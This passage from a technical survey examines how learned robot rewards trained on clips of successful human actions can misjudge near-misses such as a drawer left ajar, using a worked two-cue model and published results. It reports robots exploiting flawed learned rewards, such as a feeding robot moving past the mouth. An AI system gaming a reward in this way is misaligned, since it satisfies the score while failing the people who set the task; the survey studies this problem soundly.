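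For each stretch of video, VIP pushes earlier frames of that stretch and three pairs of neighbouring frames from other videos away from the goal. None of these frames is chosen because it shows a failed attempt. The theory also relies on success. Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal shrinks at every step if the steps follow an optimal policy. They expect this to be informative about real footage because people in the videos pursue their goals nearly optimally. The proof does not cover a person who means to shut a drawer but pushes it, leaves it ajar and walks away.

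#### LIV fixes the goal at the last frame

*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to goals stated in words and trained it on the labelled clips of the enlarged EPIC-KITCHENS. LIV also starts each stretch at a random point in the clip, but always ends it at the clip's last frame, which it uses as the goal. It therefore defines what the person was trying to reach by the frame that depends most on where the annotators chose to end the clip.

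LIV also assumes that the label describes the outcome visible in that frame. If a volunteer said "close drawer" but left the drawer ajar, LIV learns to associate "close drawer" with an ajar drawer.

To the image loss of VIP, LIV adds a term that ties the label to the last frame:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(g,l)}\left[-\log\frac{e^{(1-\gamma)S(g;l)}}{\mathbb{E}_{g'}\left[e^{(1-\gamma)S(g';l)}\right]}\right]$$

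Here $l$ is the label, $S(g;l)$ is the closeness between the last frame $g$ and the label, and $g'$ ranges over the last frames of all 512 clips in a training batch. LIV measures closeness by the angle between two lists of numbers, while VIP uses the distance between them. The term is small when the label "close drawer" is closer to the last frame of its own clip than to the last frames of the others.

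In *LIV*, Ma and colleagues derive this term from a version of the value loss that uses the label in place of the goal image. When a video is just its last frame repeated, that loss equals the text term up to a constant, so matching labels to images is a special case of it.

The two parts of the loss differ greatly in how likely they are to teach the model an end-of-clip cue. In the text term, every picture is the end of some clip. Most of these pictures may show a withdrawn hand, so the hand does little to identify the right one, while the sight of a drawer helps a lot. Clips labelled "open drawer" also provide a contrast in outcome, since they end with the drawer open. But the drawer would usually be wide open, so the model would learn little from them about a gap of two centimetres.

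The image loss instead compares the last frame with earlier frames of the same clip. If the hand leaves the picture only at the end, its absence distinguishes the last frame from nearly all the others, and the network can use it as a sign of closeness to the goal. During its initial training on human video, LIV also includes a version of the loss with the label as the goal. This version makes the same comparison, so the network can also learn to associate the label "close drawer" with a withdrawn hand.

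### Frames close in time, and sentences

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) presents an image encoder trained on Ego4D for robots that learn by imitation, and leaves open whether the encoder could supply a useful reward. Alakuijala and colleagues were among those who later tried using it for this, basing the reward on the distance between the encoder's outputs for the current view and the goal image.

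R3M draws five frames from each clip: $I_0$ from the first fifth, $I_g$ from the last fifth, and three more, $I_i$, $I_j$ and $I_k$, in order of time. The time-contrastive part of its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S(I_i;I_j)}}{e^{S(I_i;I_j)}+e^{S(I_i;I_k)}+e^{S(I_i;\tilde I)}}$$

where $S$ is again the negative distance between the network's outputs for two frames, and $\tilde I$ is a frame from another clip. The loss falls when $I_i$ is closer to $I_j$ than to the later frame $I_k$ or to the other clip. It does not involve a goal, and it applies equally to the beginning, middle and end of an action.

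The language part uses a second network, $G$, that scores whether the change from the first frame to a later one completes the sentence $l$. Its loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{G(I_0,I_+,l)}}{e^{G(I_0,I_+,l)}+e^{G(I_0,I_-,l)}+e^{G(\tilde I_0,\tilde I,l)}}$$

where $I_+$ is the frame that should score higher, $I_-$ is the frame that should score lower, and $\tilde I_0$ and $\tilde I$ are two frames from another clip, which the sentence does not describe. In practice Nair and colleagues use three other clips. The pairs from within a clip are:

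| Should score higher | Should score lower |
|---|---|
| $I_g$, from the last fifth | $I_0$, the first frame again |
| $I_j$ | the earlier frame $I_i$ |
| $I_k$ | the earlier frame $I_j$ |

The frame from the end of the clip is therefore compared with one in which nothing has happened yet, which is an easy comparison. If the first frame shows a drawer wide open, a frame with the drawer pushed most of the way in looks visibly different, and so does a frame from which the hand has gone. The other two pairs require finer distinctions, but all their frames come from a single attempt, which the sentence describes as having happened. R3M is also less sensitive than LIV to the exact moment of the cut, because it draws $I_g$ from the whole last fifth of the clip.

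#### How the Ego4D clips were cut

Nair and colleagues write that each recording contains many shorter clips, each with a sentence attached, and refer readers to their code for how they sampled the videos. Ego4D's single timestamps do not determine where a clip starts and ends, and Nair and colleagues do not give a rule for this. VIP uses the same prepared clips. Ma and colleagues report that there are about 72,000 of them, each 10 to 150 frames long, with 4.3 million frames in total, but they do not give the rule either.

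Neither paper therefore supports the claim that these clips end around when the action is completed. If the clips were windows around a timestamp, many would stop too early or run into the next action. This would weaken the link between a clip's ending and success, and make the ending a poor guide to the goal.

### Ranking frames by their order

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, drop the idea of measuring time and keep only the order. They assume that a good demonstration gets steadily closer to its goal, so a later frame should always rank above an earlier one. A network $u$ gives each frame a number, and for a frame $s_i$ that comes after $s_j$ in the same demonstration the loss is

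$$-\log\frac{e^{u(s_i)}}{e^{u(s_i)}+e^{u(s_j)}}$$

The loss shrinks as $u(s_i)$ rises above $u(s_j)$. The method then converts $u(s)$ into a progress score between 0 and 1, $p(s)=1/(1+e^{-u(s)})$. The last frame ranks above all the others in its clip, so whatever marks the end of the demonstrations tends to get the highest score.

Yang and colleagues warn that a robot that pursues this score alone will exploit it by finding views unlike any in the demonstrations. They illustrate this with a maze on a flat plane, where the ranking network gave high scores to areas that the expert had never entered. They therefore add a second network, $D$, which learns to tell frames of the demonstrations from frames that the robot produced while practising. The full reward is

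$$r(s)=\log p(s)+\alpha\big(\log D(s)-\log(1-D(s))\big)$$

where $D(s)$ is the estimated probability that the frame comes from a demonstration and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this part.

Unlike the other methods, Rank2Reward uses the robot's own failures as training examples. If the robot keeps leaving the drawer ajar and the demonstrations never show an ajar drawer without a hand, $D$ can learn to give that view a lower score. However, the label depends on whether the frame came from the robot or a demonstration, so a frame in which the robot has closed the drawer also counts as a negative. Such a frame keeps a decent score only because it resembles the demonstrations. $D$ can also rely on differences unrelated to the drawer, and Yang and colleagues list its sensitivity to background changes among the method's limitations.

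#### The version for Ego4D

For Ego4D, Yang and colleagues changed the method so that one model could handle many tasks. The last frame of each clip becomes the goal, and the ranking network estimates progress towards it. No robot practises, so the training no longer includes robot failures. $D$ instead learns whether a frame and a goal come from the same clip, with frames from other clips as negative examples.

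The footage comes from the part of Ego4D about hands and objects. It consists of 27,000 clips at 10 frames per second, with 2.16 million frames in total, or 80 frames (eight seconds) per clip. The clips of Grauman and colleagues are also eight seconds long and continue for four seconds after the described moment. If these are the same clips, the last frame, which has a special role in this version, often won't show the completion of the action.

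To test this version, Yang and colleagues picked four unused clips at random and scored each with its own last frame as the goal, then with a goal image from elsewhere. The reward rose overall with the correct goal, but was lower and did not rise consistently with the wrong one. A model could produce the lower scores without understanding the action, by detecting that the goal image shows a different room.

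### Matching and classifying whole clips

The remaining methods judge a whole video instead of single frames. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a network called DVD, for Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator, to tell whether two videos show the same task. Its loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log R_\theta(d,d^{+})+\log\left(1-R_\theta(d,d^{-})\right)\right]$$

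where $R_\theta$ is the estimated probability that two videos match, $d$ is any video, $d^{+}$ is another with the same task label, and $d^{-}$ is one with a different label. The human clips come from Something-Something, and some robot demonstrations go into the mix. To choose an action, the system compares a person's demonstration with predicted videos of what the robot might do, and picks from the best matches.

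DVD uses no goal frame, and its training inputs often leave out the end of a clip. Each input is a random run of 20 to 40 consecutive frames, which for a 45-frame clip includes the last frame only about 7% of the time. This makes it hard for the network to learn to rely on an end-of-clip cue. However, one excerpt labelled "Closing something" may show a drawer sliding shut while another stops with the drawer still open, and the loss trains the network to treat both as the same task, so some unfinished closings count as positive examples.

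Chen and colleagues used up to 15 of the 174 classes, none of which involves pretending. The closest is "Poking something so lightly it doesn't move", which they chose because it was relevant to what the simulated robot could do. A light poke resembles a failed push, so pairing it with a real push gives DVD a contrast between an action that has an effect and a similar one that doesn't. The selection has no such counterpart for closing, although the dataset includes a class for pretending to close something. The clips of pretending did influence DVD indirectly, because it compares videos using an encoder pretrained on the whole dataset.

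Concept2Robot, which Shao, Migimatsu and colleagues published in 2020, uses a more direct method. According to Chen and colleagues, its reward is the score that a 174-class classifier gives to the desired task's class. The usual loss for such a classifier is $-\log p_y(v)$, where $p_y(v)$ is the probability it assigns to the correct class $y$ of clip $v$. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so to give a clip of a real closing a high score for "closing", the classifier has to give it a low score for "pretending to close", and the reverse for a clip of a pretended closing.

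Concept2Robot, the oldest method here, is therefore the only one whose main training contrasts successes with deliberate near-misses of the same action. HOLD and VIP lack this contrast because they work without labels so that they can learn from any video. The contrast is coarse, however, since a person who pretends to close a drawer may leave it wide open. A classifier could learn to reject that and still accept a drawer left open by two centimetres.

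The table lists what each method compares. A network may still generalise correctly to endings it never saw, even if these comparisons don't determine how it treats them.

| Method and human video | Goal or positive example | What counts as worse | Failed ending against successful one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD, Something-Something | Any later frame of the clip; in the contrastive version, a frame close in time | Frames further away in time | No; pretended actions included but unlabelled |
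| VIP, Ego4D | Last frame of a random stretch | Earlier frames; frames from other clips | No |
| LIV, EPIC-KITCHENS | Last frame of the clip, and its label | Earlier frames; last frames of other clips | No, though "open drawer" endings compete with "close drawer" endings |
| R3M, Ego4D | Frames close in time; later frames that fit the sentence, including one from the last fifth | Frames further away in time; earlier frames; frames from other clips | No |
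| Rank2Reward, demonstrations of one task | Later frames; all demonstration frames | Earlier frames; all frames from the robot's practice | Partly; the robot's failures are negatives, but so are its successes |
| Rank2Reward, Ego4D | Last frame of the clip as goal; frames from the same clip | Earlier frames; frames from other clips | No |
| DVD, up to 15 Something-Something classes | Another clip of the same class | Clips of other classes | Only through the class of pokes that move nothing; no pretended actions |
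| Concept2Robot, Something-Something | Clips of the desired class | Clips of the other 173 classes | Yes, for actions that have a pretended or failed class |

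## What clips of successful attempts leave undetermined

Most reward-learning losses never compare a failed ending with a successful one, so something other than the training clips must determine how a failed ending scores. A simplified version of the drawer task shows how much the clips leave undetermined.

### Two cues that always change together

Describe each frame of a "close the drawer" clip by two numbers. Let $c$ be 1 if the drawer is shut and 0 if it isn't, and let $h$ be 1 if the hand has withdrawn and 0 if it is still on the drawer. Suppose that every clip starts with the hand on an open drawer, and that both cues switch from 0 to 1 in the last frame. The reward should be 1 for that frame and 0 for the frames before it. The simplest candidates give each cue a weight and add the results:

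$$r(c,h)=a\,c+b\,h$$

Before the last frame both cues are 0, so any weights give the right score. In the last frame both are 1, so the score is right whenever $a+b=1$. A reward that depends only on the drawer ($a=1$, $b=0$) fits the clips perfectly, as does one that depends only on the hand ($a=0$, $b=1$) or any split between the two. A drawer left ajar has $c=0$ and $h=1$, so its score is $b$, which the clips do not determine. More clips of this kind would not determine $b$ either, because they would only repeat the equation $a+b=1$.

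A shut drawer with the hand still on it scores $a=1-b$, so the reward scores this real success too low by the same amount that it scores the near-miss too high.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe the same situation in general terms. They collect all the predictors that do almost equally well into one set,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal{F}\mid \mathcal{L}_p(f)\le\varepsilon\}$$

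where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every predictor the model could become, $\mathcal{L}_p(f)$ is the average error of $f$ on data from source $p$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Testing on held-out clips from the same collection can't show which member is right, because they all give nearly the same answers there. In one of their examples, many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain. The drain follows the illness much as the hand's withdrawal follows the closing of the drawer. Both cues fail in the cases that matter most, an untreated patient and a failed closing.

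According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a training procedure that responds only to held-out performance chooses arbitrarily among predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. The choice is arbitrary with respect to the task, but training still makes some of these predictors more likely than others.

### Why training may favour the hand

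A two-centimetre gap is a thin dark strip in the image, whereas a hand covers a good part of it. To represent this, let the model receive $0.2c$ instead of $c$, and $h$ as before, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Fitting the last frame now requires

$$0.2\,w_1+w_2=1$$

Many pairs of weights still satisfy this. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both start at zero, every step changes them in the ratio 0.2 to 1, since that is the ratio of the inputs in the last frame. Training therefore ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution:

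$$(w_1,w_2)=\frac{(0.2,\;1)}{0.2^2+1^2}\approx(0.192,\;0.962)$$

| State | $c$ | $h$ | In the clips? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, hand on the drawer | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Shut, hand gone | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Ajar, hand gone | 0 | 1 | No | 0.96 |
| Shut, hand on the drawer | 1 | 0 | No | 0.04 |

The model gives the near-miss almost the maximum score and the real success, with the hand still in place, a score of almost zero, even though it makes no errors on its training data.

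In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In the drawer clips, the two cues are equally predictive, but the hand is more available because its input is five times as large. Hermann and colleagues tested this kind of advantage with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class 90% of the time. A standard image network relied more on whichever shape was larger. When one shape was four times as large as the other, the network favoured it even when its colour was less predictive.

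Real clips often show the drawer wide open before the hand arrives, which the drawer model leaves out. Those frames have a target of 0, so a network that fits them can't give a high score just because no hand is visible. But it can learn to reward "no hand, and not wide open", which fits every frame and still gives a high score to a drawer left ajar.

### What an extra clip can settle

Adding a single clip of a failed closing, in which the hand withdraws from a drawer left ajar, settles the weights if its last frame is labelled 0. The inputs for that frame are 0 and 1, so an exact fit requires $w_2=0$, and the earlier equation then gives $w_1=5$. The failed closing now scores 0, and a shut drawer scores 1 wherever the hand is. Similarly, Lee and colleagues point out that labelling one image of a cow in a desert is enough to settle whether a classifier should recognise cows or grass.

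Adding clips that are cut short and relabelled as incomplete doesn't change the model's weights, however many are added. The last frame of such a clip shows an open drawer with the hand on it, so both inputs are 0 and the model already gives the correct score of 0. Rewinding a clip also adds no new combination of cues, because it shows the same frames in reverse. Liang and colleagues point out that clipping teaches a model to give partial credit to a truncated attempt, and rewinding teaches it to score backward playback lower, whereas a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forwards in time. Both changes may still help a real network in ways that a model with two inputs can't represent, but experiments would have to test this.

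The single near-miss is so powerful here partly because the model can only add. Real networks can also combine cues, so at least four simple rules fit the original clips:

| Rule for a score of 1 | Ajar, hand gone | Shut, hand on the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer shut | 0 | 1 |
| Hand gone | 1 | 0 |
| Drawer shut and hand gone | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer shut or hand gone | 1 | 1 |

A labelled near-miss rules out "hand gone" and "drawer shut or hand gone". It leaves "drawer shut and hand gone", which would penalise a robot for resting its gripper on a drawer it had closed. Ruling that out requires a successful clip that ends with the hand still on the drawer. A training set therefore needs varied successes as well as failures.

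In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show what can happen when training data include bad attempts but leave out some combinations. They trained rewards on 52,326 comparisons between better and worse attempts at simulated tasks, then let simulated robots maximise the learned rewards. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth, and most of the recorded attempts approached from the front. The learned reward was higher for moving further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head.

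| Task | Comparisons judged correctly in testing | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward also scored the resulting bad behaviour higher than that of the robot trained on the true reward. The search for high scores had therefore worked, and the reward was at fault. These rewards took numerical descriptions of the scene as input instead of images, so the embodiment gap can't explain the errors.

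### Cutting too late and too early

So far the drawer has shut and the hand has gone in the same frame. In a real clip there is usually some time between the two, and a training method has to give those frames a score as well. Take a clip of 40 frames in which the drawer closes by one centimetre per frame until it shuts at frame 30, and the hand is out of view by frame 38. A common way of labelling progress is to divide the frame's number by the length of the clip. The labels then depend on where someone cut it:

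| Last frame kept | 4 cm open (frame 26) | 2 cm open (frame 28) | Just shut, hand on it (frame 30) | Hand gone (frame 38) | End of the full clip (frame 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 26 | 1.00 | – | – | – | – |

With the late cut at frame 40, the finished task is labelled 0.75, and only a view without the hand is labelled 1.00. The labels therefore reward withdrawing the hand, rather than just leaving the weights undetermined. If a model learns separate values for the drawer's position and the hand's position and adds them, shutting the last two centimetres is worth 0.05 and removing the hand is worth 0.25. A drawer two centimetres open with the hand gone then scores 0.95, while a shut drawer with a hand still on it scores 0.75.

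The penalty for finishing slowly would also grow with the length of the ending. Liang and colleagues observe this in a model that learns from timestamps to predict how many seconds remain. Speed, pauses and the point at which a recording counts as complete all affect its training targets.

Cutting the clip at frame 30 removes the reward for withdrawing the hand, since no remaining frame shows the hand gone. But the clip still contains no failed attempt to close the drawer, and the time labels still give a drawer two centimetres open a score of 0.93. That may be a fair measure of progress, but a robot's owner who wants the drawer shut needs a shut drawer to score much higher than a nearly shut one, and the labels treat the last step like any other. The clip also doesn't show how a withdrawn hand should affect the score, so a network's response to one depends on what it learned elsewhere.

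If the clip instead ends too early, at frame 26, the success label goes to a drawer that is still four centimetres open. That label defines a false goal, and more clips cut the same way would reinforce it. A late cut keeps the completed state in the clip, so a researcher who knew when the drawer shut could correct the labels, but an early cut removes that state.

### Learning from successes and unlabelled attempts

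The lack of labelled failures is a familiar problem in machine learning. In *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Bekker and Davis (2018) review methods for training a classifier when some positive examples are labelled and the rest of the data is unlabelled and might be positive or negative. One of their examples is medical records, which list the illnesses doctors have diagnosed but rarely those a patient doesn't have. For a robot, the labelled positives would be clips of successes, and the unlabelled examples would be its own attempts.

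Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, apply this to rewards. Where methods such as Rank2Reward count every attempt by the robot as a failure, even the successful ones, Xu and Denil treat the attempts as a mixture. If $\eta$ is the proportion of successes in it, the average penalty for errors is

$$R=\eta R_P^{+}+R_U^{-}-\eta R_P^{-}$$

Here $R_P^{+}$ is the model's penalty on the demonstrations if we count them as successes, $R_P^{-}$ is its penalty on them if we count them as failures, and $R_U^{-}$ is its penalty on the unlabelled attempts if we count them all as failures. The subtraction removes what real successes add to $R_U^{-}$.

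Suppose a robot makes 100 attempts at closing the drawer and withdraws its gripper every time, leaving the drawer shut 40 times and ajar 60 times. With $\eta=0.4$, the formula in effect subtracts 40 shut-drawer outcomes from the 100 attempts and treats the remaining 60 as failures, which identifies the near-misses even though nobody labelled them. The clips alone can't do this because they lack the combination of a withdrawn gripper and an ajar drawer, which appears only in the robot's own attempts.

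The method relies on several assumptions, including that $\eta$ is known. If a researcher sets it to 0.2 in this example, the formula subtracts only 20 shut drawers and counts the other 20 as failures, so a shut drawer gets a score of one half. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that the data can't determine $\eta$ without further assumptions, since an example may lack a label because positives are rare or because few of them were labeled. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020), which uses the same formula for rewards, simply sets $\eta$ to 0.5.

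Most of these methods also assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, but clips that always end with the hand out of view are not a random sample of closed drawers. If some of the robot's successes end with the gripper resting on the drawer, no labelled clip resembles them, and the formula treats them as failures. The embodiment gap makes this much worse with human video, because a network that detects the robot's metal arm could reject all the robot's attempts. Human failures mislabelled as successes, which may be present in EPIC-KITCHENS, also violate the assumption that every labelled positive is a success.

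Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, show that learning is possible even when the labelled positives are completely unrepresentative. Their method requires unlabelled data from both settings, here people's homes and the robot's workplace, and negatives with the same distribution in both. The second condition is unlikely to hold for drawers, because a robot may fail through a clumsy grip and a person through distraction.

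The earlier frames of a successful clip can serve as negatives, but they never show a drawer left ajar after the hand has gone. *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) studies learning when the available negatives cover only some kinds of negative, and finds that using them can improve on positive-unlabelled learning. The method still relies on unlabelled examples to cover the missing kinds.

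Recording the outcome of every attempt removes the need to guess $\eta$. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, training a model on a robot's successes and failures to predict at each moment the probability that the attempt will succeed. *Robometer* (2026) adds failed robot attempts to expert robot data and human video, including EPIC-KITCHENS.

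### What else might decide the score

#### Features learned elsewhere

A reward model usually starts from a network that has already learned from millions of other images, and this may have taught it to notice whether drawers are shut. In the drawer model, that would change the figure 0.2. If the input for completion is $kc$, the minimum-norm solution gives the near-miss a score of

$$r(0,1)=\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

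When the gap is as prominent as the hand ($k=1$), the near-miss still scores 0.5. The gap has to be three times as prominent as the hand to bring the score down to 0.1. Pretraining could achieve this, and Liang and colleagues agree that distinctions missing from the labels may transfer from pretraining. But the network must then represent a small gap strongly at the robot's camera angle, and training on the clips must not weaken that representation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that models tend to rely more on a shortcut when the relevant feature is noisier. If the gap is invisible in some views, the hand may predict the label better than any visible feature of the drawer.

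#### Clips that end at different moments

Annotators often disagree about when an action ends, so some clips will stop with the hand still on a shut drawer. One such clip, labelled 1, would force $w_2=0$ if the model had to fit it exactly. Practical training rarely works that way, because researchers stop early or penalise large weights. Suppose that training minimises the average squared error over the clip endings plus 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights:

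| Clips ending with the hand on a shut drawer | Score of the near-miss | Score of a shut drawer with the hand on it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Uneven cutting helps, but a tenth of the clips is not enough to make the reward higher for the real success. This also assumes that all the cuts come after completion. Cutting too early would add false successes, which would weaken the link between the hand and the label.

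Neural networks may need even more exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input agrees with the label except in a proportion $\lambda$ of examples. They prove that if $\lambda$ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the network becomes almost perfect on the ordinary examples and almost always wrong on the exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. In their simulations with larger, constant values of $\lambda$, the network can learn the true rule, though it keeps the shortcut as well. A simplified calculation for a single unit of the network gives the growth rate of the true feature as

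$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which comes to about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are.

However, their exceptions go both ways, with the cue sometimes present without the label and sometimes absent when the label is present. Success-only clips with varied endings provide only one kind of exception, successes in which the hand has not withdrawn. These rule out "hand gone" and "drawer shut and hand gone", but "drawer shut or hand gone" still fits every clip and still accepts the near-miss. Varying where successful clips end cannot rule it out, because that requires an example of a withdrawn hand next to a drawer that isn't shut.

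#### Goal images and expected movements

Comparing the current view with a goal image that clearly shows a shut drawer can help, depending on how the network measures the difference. If it represents each view as $(0.2c,\,h)$ and the goal image shows no hand, the near-miss is at a distance of 0.2 from the goal, while a shut drawer with the hand on it is at a distance of 1, so the hand's absence again outweighs the drawer's state. A better goal image would show the gripper where it will be when the robot finishes, so that only the drawer can differ between success and failure. This requires knowing the gripper's final position in advance, and the network must still distinguish a slightly open drawer from a shut one.

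A more fundamental objection is that clips of successes show movements as well as states. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change over a short period, and reward the robot when the actual change has a similar direction and size. They argue that this can expose a wrong or stalled movement even if the resulting view looks close to completion. In the drawer task, the model would predict that the drawer closes the last two centimetres, but the drawer would stay open.

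The near-miss's score depends on the length of the period. If the period covers both the closing of the drawer and the withdrawal, the expected change is $(0.2,\,1)$ and the near-miss produces $(0,\,1)$. These vectors have almost the same direction and length, so Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the near-miss 0.96 out of 1. If the period covers only the closing, the expected change is $(0.2,\,0)$, and the near-miss produces no change and scores about −0.3. A model can therefore detect this failure from successful clips alone, provided that it scores the closing separately from the withdrawal and that its representation of the scene captures two centimetres of movement.

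## Tests of whether models can recognise failed actions in human video

Pretraining might teach a model to notice whether a drawer is shut, even if the clips used to train the reward do not. Recognition tests on videos of people can check whether it does.

Du and colleagues ran such a test on Ego4D. They fine-tuned the visual layers of Flamingo, a pretrained three-billion-parameter model, to answer whether a person had successfully done what the narration described. They counted clips containing the PNR frame, in which the object starts to change, as successes. For negative examples, they used the part of the same eight-second clip before the PRE frame.

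The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of successes and negatives that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 50% |
| No fine-tuning, four worked examples in the prompt | 52% |
| Fine-tuned, on held-out videos | 62% |
| Fine-tuned, on its own training clips | 99% |

The negatives show unfinished actions rather than near-misses. In a clip of someone closing a drawer, the negative part would show the drawer open before the push. An abandoned attempt can also count as a positive if it passes the point of no return (PNR). The model therefore only had to detect whether the change had begun, which is easier than judging whether the action succeeded, as a reward requires. At 62% accuracy, it would still misclassify about 76 of 200 clips in a balanced set.

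The gap between 99% and 62% could arise because the model memorised incidental details of its training clips, or because the held-out videos also contained unfamiliar tasks. A model that had learned the right features for familiar actions might still fail on new ones. Any memorised details would have to be quite specific, because both kinds of example come from the same eight seconds, so the kitchen or the person's sleeves cannot distinguish them. Du and colleagues report no human score for these clips, so it is unclear how far 62% is below the achievable maximum.

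### Pretended actions

Something-Something provides a harder test because its pretended actions resemble the real ones and have their own labels. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues tested a network on all 174 classes. It labelled only 11.5% of clips correctly, and they found many of the deliberately subtle classes barely distinguishable. *Human-like Relational Models for Activity Recognition in Video* (2021) reported that a network given the positions of the objects still often confused putting something next to an object with pretending to do so.

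The same paper describes different ways people pretend to take something out of a container. Some take the object out and put it back, and others pass a hand over it once or several times. In every version the object is still there at the end, so a model that checks for the object can ignore the hand's path.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results. It compared four pretrained video encoders of similar size, kept each one fixed, and trained the same small network on top to name the action. The two V-JEPA models had learned to predict an abstract description of hidden parts of a video. VideoMAEv2 had learned to reconstruct the hidden pixels, and VideoPrism had learned partly by matching videos with text.

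| Encoder | Clips named correctly, all 174 classes |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 71.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 70.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.8% |
| VideoPrism | 29.9% |

Alrasheed and colleagues then tested the encoders on 1,992 clips from 22 classes of pretended or failed actions. Both V-JEPA models beat VideoMAEv2 on nearly every class. Their lead was larger in the 13 classes where only a missing contact or effect shows that the action is pretended, such as pretending to pour. Failing or pretending to twist something and pretending to take something from somewhere were among the three hardest classes for all four encoders. The researchers attribute this to movements too ambiguous for any encoder to resolve.

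This is good evidence that current encoders retain information about whether an action had its effect. It is weaker evidence about rewards, because the network on top of the encoder was trained on labelled examples of every pretended action, and most reward-learning methods do not use such examples. The scoring also treats all misclassifications as equally wrong. In a reward for closing, mistaking "pretending to close" for "pretending to open" would do little harm, but mistaking it for "closing" would reward a failure.

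Pretending may also be easier to detect than failing. Alrasheed and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate their movements when they pretend, and that this helped VideoMAEv2 separate some pretended actions from real ones. Exaggeration would then be another shortcut, and it would not help a model detect that someone sincerely tried to close a drawer but left it ajar. Alrasheed and colleagues also list pretending to close something among the nine classes that a model can recognise from coarser movement, so success on that class is weak evidence that a model would notice a drawer left open by two centimetres.

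#### Questions about video

Models that answer questions in words can attempt similar tests without training on the labels. *Perception Test 2025* (Heyward, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that added 269 questions about fake or deliberately incorrect actions. In one video, a person tries to cover several containers, and coloured bars mark five stretches of time. The model has to pick the stretch in which the lid was too small and fell into the container.

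The best entry without task-specific training used the model Seed 1.6 Vision, with a second model as a backup. It correctly answered 65.4% of the 1,842 new questions, where guessing would give 20%, and 83.7% of the older three-choice questions. Questions about pretended actions make up 15% of the new set and have no separate score, so accuracy on them could be much higher or lower than 65.4%. The questions also help the model by stating that a failure occurred and describing it, whereas a model used as a reward would have to determine whether one occurred.

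*Action Without Interaction* (2025) suggests one reason why a model might recognise an action but misjudge its outcome. On 33 clips from Something-Something, the tested models could name actions and objects but could not reliably locate the physical interaction, such as the contact between hand and object. A model with this weakness could correctly describe a clip as "closing a drawer" without identifying where the drawer was when the hand let go. The sample is small, and newer models may do better.

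### Detecting the moment of completion

*Detecting the Moment of Completion* (Heidarivincheh, Mirmehdi and Damen, 2017) studied action completion using RGBD-AC, a dataset of 414 recordings of eight people switching, plugging in, opening, pulling, picking up or drinking something. The researchers made about half of the attempts fail, for example by locking a drawer that someone was about to open. An observer marked the first frame, if any, in which the goal was clearly achieved.

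For each action, the researchers fine-tuned a neural network to distinguish frames before the moment of completion from those after it. They passed its output to a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that here allowed a single change from "unfinished" to "finished". Trained on both complete and incomplete recordings, the system placed completion within ten frames of the observer's mark in 75.1% of the complete recordings.

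Heidarivincheh and colleagues then trained the system on complete recordings only. It became slightly better at finding completion in complete recordings but clearly worse on incomplete ones, where it tended to report a completion that had not happened. The errors were especially common for switching a light and drinking. They concluded that training only on successes may teach the network the wrong features.

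In the light switch action, the room visibly changes when the light goes on or off. When the training data included failures, the system's F1 score on this action was 99.9 out of 100 (F1 combines how many of the finished frames a system finds with how often it is right when it reports one). The images therefore contained a very clear cue to success, but training on successes alone did not make the system rely on it. The drawer argument predicts this result for clips in which the hand's movement and the change in the object always occur together.

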